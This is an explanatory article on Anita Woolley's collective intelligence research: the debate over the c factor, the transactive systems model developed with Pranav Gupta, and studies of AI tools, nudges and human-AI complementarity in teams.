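In 2021, Rowe and colleagues combined 19 samples with 1,359 groups. On average, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, though results varied widely across studies. In the smaller set of studies that also measured members' IQ, average IQ had almost no relationship with performance, which seems to favor *c*. However, three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the correlation for average IQ at about 0.28, so the *c* studies may have used unusual tasks or measured individual IQ poorly.

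Their most worrying finding is that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce *c* succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. This makes the number of successful replications less reassuring than it looks, but it need not mean that anyone did anything wrong. Woolley's associates used similar tests, while the independent researchers often changed them, and Bates and Gupta's results count as a failure only because of how they interpreted the factor.

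Also in 2021, Christoph Riedl, Young Ji Kim, Pranav Gupta, Malone and Woolley published *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined data from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, found strong support for a general factor, and showed that it predicted performance on separate tasks.

The analysis also changed the explanation for *c*. How a group works together predicted *c* best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. The share of women again predicted performance, and social perceptiveness again accounted for the link, so the 2010 gender result now has much firmer support than it had at first.

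This dataset largely resolves the complaint that the early studies were too small, but not the complaint about independence, because the authors include the people who proposed *c*. The ranking of causes also needs caution. Researchers observe a group's process while it is working, whereas they can measure its members' skills beforehand. A measure taken during the work will tend to predict the result better, just as the halftime score predicts the winner better than the team list does.

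Independent results have remained less favorable. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in groups and found that two factors fit the results better than one. Collective intelligence was not significantly related to turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women, but it was moderately related to conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized and hardworking. The nonsignificant results are weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 85 students make only about 30 groups, and by Rowe's earlier calculations a study of that size would detect a moderate correlation little more than a third of the time.

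Woolley's own research has since also supported the idea that *c* has parts. In a November 2025 preprint, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley reanalyzed data from the same 1,356 groups and compared several models of how the task scores were related. The best model placed three separate factors, collective memory, attention and reasoning, under a general one. It fit especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to develop shared habits. The three factors match those in the transactive systems model, a theory Woolley had developed with Pranav Gupta.

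This result helps explain how *c* could be real and still predict some tasks badly. A group might be good at reasoning together but poor at keeping track of who knows what, and its overall score would then mislead a manager about both abilities. Individual intelligence has a similar structure, with narrower abilities under *g*. But the preprint reuses the 2021 data, so it refines the earlier conclusion without independently testing it. Other analyses divide the results differently. The two factors in *High-performing teams*, for example, correspond to a distinction in individual IQ research between solving new problems and using acquired knowledge.

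Researchers still disagree, less about whether scores on group tasks tend to correlate than about what the correlation means and how far it extends. Rowe and colleagues examined 171 correlations between group tasks in 2021 and found that 95 percent were positive. Those correlations could come from an ability that belongs to the group, from the members' own intelligence, from their effort, or from some mixture of these. Researchers could separate the first two by giving the same kinds of tests to individuals and to groups, which few have done. They would also need many more groups than usual. Rowe and colleagues estimate that a study needs 84 groups to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably and 782 to detect one of 0.1, but all 19 samples they reviewed had fewer than 250.

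## Work with Pranav Gupta and others on teams that use AI

A manager can tell from a low *c* score that a team will probably struggle, but not what to change. Woolley and Pranav Gupta developed a theory of where collective intelligence comes from. Gupta completed a doctorate in organizational behavior and theory at Carnegie Mellon in 2022, and Woolley chaired the dissertation committee. Gupta later became an assistant professor of business administration at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

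Gupta and Woolley call their theory the transactive systems model, and Gupta's dissertation, *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence* (2022), explains it in detail. The theory builds on transactive memory, a group's arrangement for who remembers what, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner first described in couples. They propose that groups coordinate attention and reasoning in a similar way. Members keep a rough mental map of one another, update it as they work, and use it to decide who should do what.

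| System | What members keep track of | Sign that it works well | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Who knows what | Members specialize and rely on one another's expertise | Tasks need many different skills |
| Attention | Who is doing what | Members converge on urgent tasks at the same time | The workload is heavy |
| Reasoning | Who wants what | Members stay committed to shared goals | Goals are changing or people may leave |

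Suppose five programmers in Lisbon, Chicago and Bangalore maintain a hospital's appointment software, and it starts to double-book patients. Everyone knows that Chitra, in Bangalore, wrote the calendar code. If they go by expertise alone, they will send her the problem, even though she already has to fix a security flaw by the next day. Both jobs will then wait for her while her colleagues have little to do. If they go only by who is free, they may give the job to Tom in Chicago, who has never seen the code and could break something else. A team that keeps track of both expertise and availability will choose Ana in Lisbon, who knows the code fairly well and has time, and will find half an hour when she can talk to Chitra.

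Reasoning matters over a longer period. Chitra may be tired of answering calendar questions, while Ana would like to learn the code properly. If their colleagues notice, they can give Ana the work permanently. If they don't, Chitra may lose interest or leave, and take much of the team's memory with her. In *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, an article for psychologists, Woolley and Gupta therefore describe collective intelligence as an ability to solve problems over time as conditions change, which a single laboratory session can't fully measure.

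### Testing the model

Gupta, Woolley and their Carnegie Mellon colleague Kathleen Carley first tried out the theory in a computer simulation of six-member teams. The simulated members had skills that improved with use and faded without it, and lost time when they switched to a skill they had not used recently. Across 320 runs, the researchers varied how many skills each task needed and how quickly new tasks arrived. In every condition, teams that tracked both expertise and workload beat those that tracked only one. When tasks needed all six skills, tracking expertise alone worked better than tracking workload alone if the workload was light, but the reverse was true if it was heavy.

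In another 60 runs, members put in half their usual effort when their personal needs went unmet. Teams that kept track of what their members wanted did better. But the researchers had written the effort rule themselves, so it was bound to hurt teams that ignored motivation. The simulated members also had accurate knowledge of one another's skills and tasks, which dispersed teams find hard to get. The simulation shows that the theory is internally consistent, but not whether it describes real teams.

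Gupta studied 18 months of records from 476 open-source software projects in the community around Node.js, a widely used programming system. Mostly, volunteers run these projects from different places. Gupta measured attention by how often members tagged issues for one another and how much their activity came in bursts. He measured commitment by how steadily members participated from month to month, and memory by how much they specialized in separate parts of the code. The outcome was a score the community publishes for each project's quality and upkeep.

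Projects with more open issues per member had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.31, but the effect was much smaller where members coordinated their attention well. Projects that kept their contributors also scored higher. Adding the measures of the three systems raised the share of variation in scores that the analysis explained from 16 to 25 percent. Specialization made no detectable difference. Gupta argues that the theory would predict this, because connections between different parts of the code weren't hurting these projects, so memory had no harm to prevent. That is reasonable, but this test still doesn't support the part of the theory about memory.

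The other two results may partly result from how things were measured. The upkeep score depends on how many issues a project leaves open and how often people update the code, so a project with a backlog or few regular contributors would tend to score badly even if the theory were wrong. The 2025 preprint by Kommol and colleagues is better evidence that memory, attention and reasoning are distinct, but it doesn't show how they affect one another.

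### Bursts of messages

Woolley had already studied attention in dispersed teams with Christoph Riedl. *Teams vs. Crowds* (Riedl and Woolley, 2016), which appeared in the 2017 volume of *Academy of Management Discoveries*, reported a field experiment with 260 software developers in 50 countries. The researchers put them into 52 teams of five. Each team had ten days to write an algorithm that would choose the contents of a medical kit for a space shuttle (Nicodemo, 2018, *Remote workers should ditch long email chains for bursts of communication*).

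The researchers assigned people to teams at random and offered cash to a random half of the teams. According to PCMA, an association of event planners that quotes Riedl and Woolley on the study, the money got people to do more but did not improve the quality of their work. Burstiness, the degree to which a team's messages cluster in short periods of intense exchange, predicted quality, as did the diversity of the information that members shared. Both remained strong predictors after the researchers accounted for incentives and members' skills.

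Woolley told Your Work Friends that members of the more collectively intelligent teams worked out when their teammates were likely to be online and adjusted their own hours to match. In less coordinated teams, people sent messages whenever an idea struck them and might wait days for an answer. Behavioral Scientist's *“Bursty” Communication Can Help Remote Teams Thrive* suggests that matching hours might help because people get the answers they need during a burst of communication and can then work without interruption.

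The experiment is weaker evidence about burstiness than about money, because the teams chose when to write to one another. A team with a promising algorithm may have more to discuss and be keener to reply. The headline advice to give up long email chains therefore goes beyond the result. The researchers could test that advice directly by asking a random half of the teams to keep some common hours. Riedl also told Nicodemo that the study casts doubt on the belief that working from home lowers productivity, but all the teams worked remotely, so the study had no office teams for comparison.

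### From theory to AI tools

In a 2021 conference paper, *Articulating the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Collective Intelligence*, Gupta and Woolley applied their model to AI. They distinguished three kinds of AI: assistive AI supports one person's thinking, coach AI prompts people to work together better, and diagnostic AI monitors a group for signs of trouble. In 2023, they and the decision scientists Thuy Ngoc Nguyen and Cleotilde Gonzalez proposed a research field called COHUMAIN, short for Collective Human-Machine Intelligence.

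*Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the COHUMAIN proposal. The four researchers object to how the subject is divided between social scientists, who tend to underestimate technology, and technologists, who tend to underestimate social life. A tool that helps each member of a team may still make the team worse, so they want to study people and AI as one system. They ask how each member, human or artificial, comes to understand the others' goals and abilities, and how all of them then adjust to one another.

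Among the hospital programmers, AI might help a newcomer find out that Chitra wrote the calendar code, or show that she is overloaded before work piles up. It might also detect a drop in her activity and prompt a conversation about what she wants to do. The researchers found few existing tools for this last job. *Woolley and Team Explore AI’s Potential for Enhancing Teams’ Collective Intelligence* (DeJeu and Woolley, 2025) gives a more modest example, in which a team planning a presentation uses AI to build a shared store of material and so needs fewer meetings.

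Gupta and colleagues also worry about tools that do too much. A 2018 study by Gupta and Woolley found that a dashboard showing who knew what harmed performance in teams small enough for members to keep track themselves. People who no longer need to learn about their colleagues may stop doing so. The researchers suspect that software that assigns everyone's tasks would similarly harm attention and motivation. Their evidence for this is weaker. They cite Woolley's 2008 experiment on expertise and planning, which bears at best indirectly on automated assignments.

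The researchers also question whose goals the AI serves. A company that sells a team assistant wants a profit, and its product may come to influence users more than they can influence it. The researchers argue that unless people have clear ways to shape an AI agent's goals, a group could become less intelligent as the agents grow more capable. As they point out, a human employee also serves an employer's goals, but colleagues can usually ask the employee about those goals.

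### Nudges that helped and nudges that backfired

Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration*, tested a simple form of coaching. A nudge is a prompt that encourages some behavior without requiring it. The researchers recruited more than 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and put them into 168 temporary groups of three or four. They randomly gave each group one of four automated nudges or none. The Tepper School of Business reported these results:

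| Nudge | Effect |
|---|---|
| Discuss members' skills and how to apply them | Raised collective intelligence |
| Discuss whether and how to divide the work, and agree on who does what | None |
| Discuss assignments, find gaps, resolve conflicts and check off finished work | Weakened the group's strategy, which indirectly lowered collective intelligence |
| See live feedback on how much effort each member is contributing | Reduced total effort, which indirectly lowered collective intelligence |

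The successful nudge fits the 2008 result on planning how to use expertise. More surprisingly, agreeing on who would do what made no difference. Perhaps strangers who divide up a job before learning one another's skills have little basis for dividing it sensibly.

The effort display failed, though many managers would probably want one. Members who saw that they were doing more than the others may have decided to slow down. The checklist, which also failed, may have taken too much time for a short task. These explanations are guesses, and with about 34 groups in each condition, the one success among four nudges could be partly luck. The groups were also short-lived, like those in the 1998 experiment, so colleagues who work together for longer might react differently.

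Gupta concluded that even simple, well-meant tools can do more harm than good, but he also saw promise in nudges based on AI that can better interpret social situations. Such AI might avoid interrupting a group that is already doing well, but it would have to monitor the group closely to detect this, and monitoring also has drawbacks.

### When people think AI is judging them

Allen Brown, a doctoral student who works closely with Woolley, studies psychological safety, or how comfortable people feel taking risks or speaking up in a group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Explore How AI Can Strengthen, Not Replace, Human Collaboration* describes his finding that people felt more vulnerable when they thought an AI system was evaluating them. They felt relatively secure with another person, even when they thought someone might monitor or judge their comments. Brown says this is because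 two people in a conversation both take a risk, whereas an AI system has nothing at stake.

The university's article gives neither the sample size nor the size of the difference, so the finding is best treated as preliminary. Still, it poses a problem for the kind of AI coach that Woolley and Gupta have in mind. Woolley's group now tries to measure collective intelligence from the digital traces of ordinary work, so that software could warn a team when something is going wrong. If people know about the software and become guarded, it may damage the conversation it is meant to improve. A team could reduce this risk by keeping the data from its managers, but members would have to believe that managers could not see it.

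Woolley told the university that people are right to be sensitive about privacy, and that "often you have to give something up to get something." She and Brown also think AI could make it easier for people to speak up. On Your Work Friends, she imagined an agent that talks to each member of a divided group separately and then shows everyone that opinions differ more than they had assumed. Someone who thought they were alone in doubting a plan might then voice that doubt.

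### AI for coordination

In her main argument about AI, Woolley distinguishes production technology, which does the work, from coordination technology, which helps people do it together. Most current uses, such as writing a presentation, are production. She thinks organizations are missing a larger opportunity in coordination. In a company spread over many countries, somebody often has the answer to a colleague's problem, but neither of them knows it. An AI agent with information about what both were working on could introduce them. One would get help, the other would get recognition for what they know, and the company would get more from its existing employees. She would rather see employers use AI this way than halve their staff.

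On this view, better AI doesn't automatically make teams better and could weaken them. Woolley notes that people who once brainstormed with colleagues now do it with ChatGPT. Asked whether AI would make teams more or less collectively intelligent over the next five years, she said "the jury is still out" and that she hoped it would help.

She also wants people to keep responsibility for decisions. In 2026 she and seven co-authors, led by Gonzalez, published a framework in *PNAS Nexus* for human–AI complementarity, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, achieving this depends partly on the team's composition, its training and whether people trust the AI to the right degree. The framework again uses memory, attention and reasoning, this time as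 work that a team can divide between people and machines. In Woolley's summary, AI should expand what people can notice, remember and reason through, while people supply "context, judgment, and accountability."

Complementarity requires a team of people and AI to do better than either would alone. If doctors diagnose 70 percent of cases correctly, an AI system 85 percent, and the two together 80 percent, AI has helped the doctors, but the team hasn't achieved complementarity because the AI would have done better alone. As AI improves, people will find it harder to add accuracy. Accountability is another reason to involve them, since a patient may want a responsible person to make the decision even if it is slightly less accurate. Complementarity and accountability are both goals in the framework, but organizations will sometimes have to choose between them.

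Woolley and her collaborators have been less consistent about what to call AI. The 2023 COHUMAIN paper denies that AI agents are people's "cultural peers" but also refers to "AI-based teammates." According to Carnegie Mellon University, the COHUMAIN researchers caution against treating AI like any other teammate and prefer a partner that works under human direction. Woolley later said on the podcast that "collaborator" is probably a useful mental model, because an agent that helps a team proactively can't wait for instructions at every step.

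This tension mostly goes away if "collaborator" refers to how much initiative an agent takes and "teammate" to its standing in the group. An agent can introduce Ana to Chitra without asking anyone first, and nobody has to think it shares responsibility for the software. The tension returns when the agent starts moving tasks between them. That is proactive help with attention, but it is also management, and Woolley thinks AI is better suited to facilitating than to managing.

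Karim Lakhani had worked with Riedl and Woolley on Boudreau, Gaule and colleagues (2014), *From Crowds to Collaborators*, an earlier paper about what appears to be the same 52 teams of developers. With other co-authors, he later ran a field experiment that directly challenges the value of teams, published in *Organization Science* as *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026). It tested how AI affects performance, the combining of expertise, and social engagement. A 2025 working-paper version covered 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Technical and commercial staff normally favored ideas from their own side of the business, but with AI both came up with more balanced proposals.

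This supports Woolley's worry that AI reduces the need to collaborate, but it also challenges her theory, because knowing which colleague to ask is less valuable if AI can supply much of what the colleague knows. However, two people working on one product idea have little to coordinate, and in this experiment they used AI to help produce the idea, which is the use Woolley considers overrated. A test of her alternative would need larger teams whose members have information that no AI system has, such as what a particular customer said last week. Some teams would use AI to write their proposals, and others would use it to find out which member to ask.
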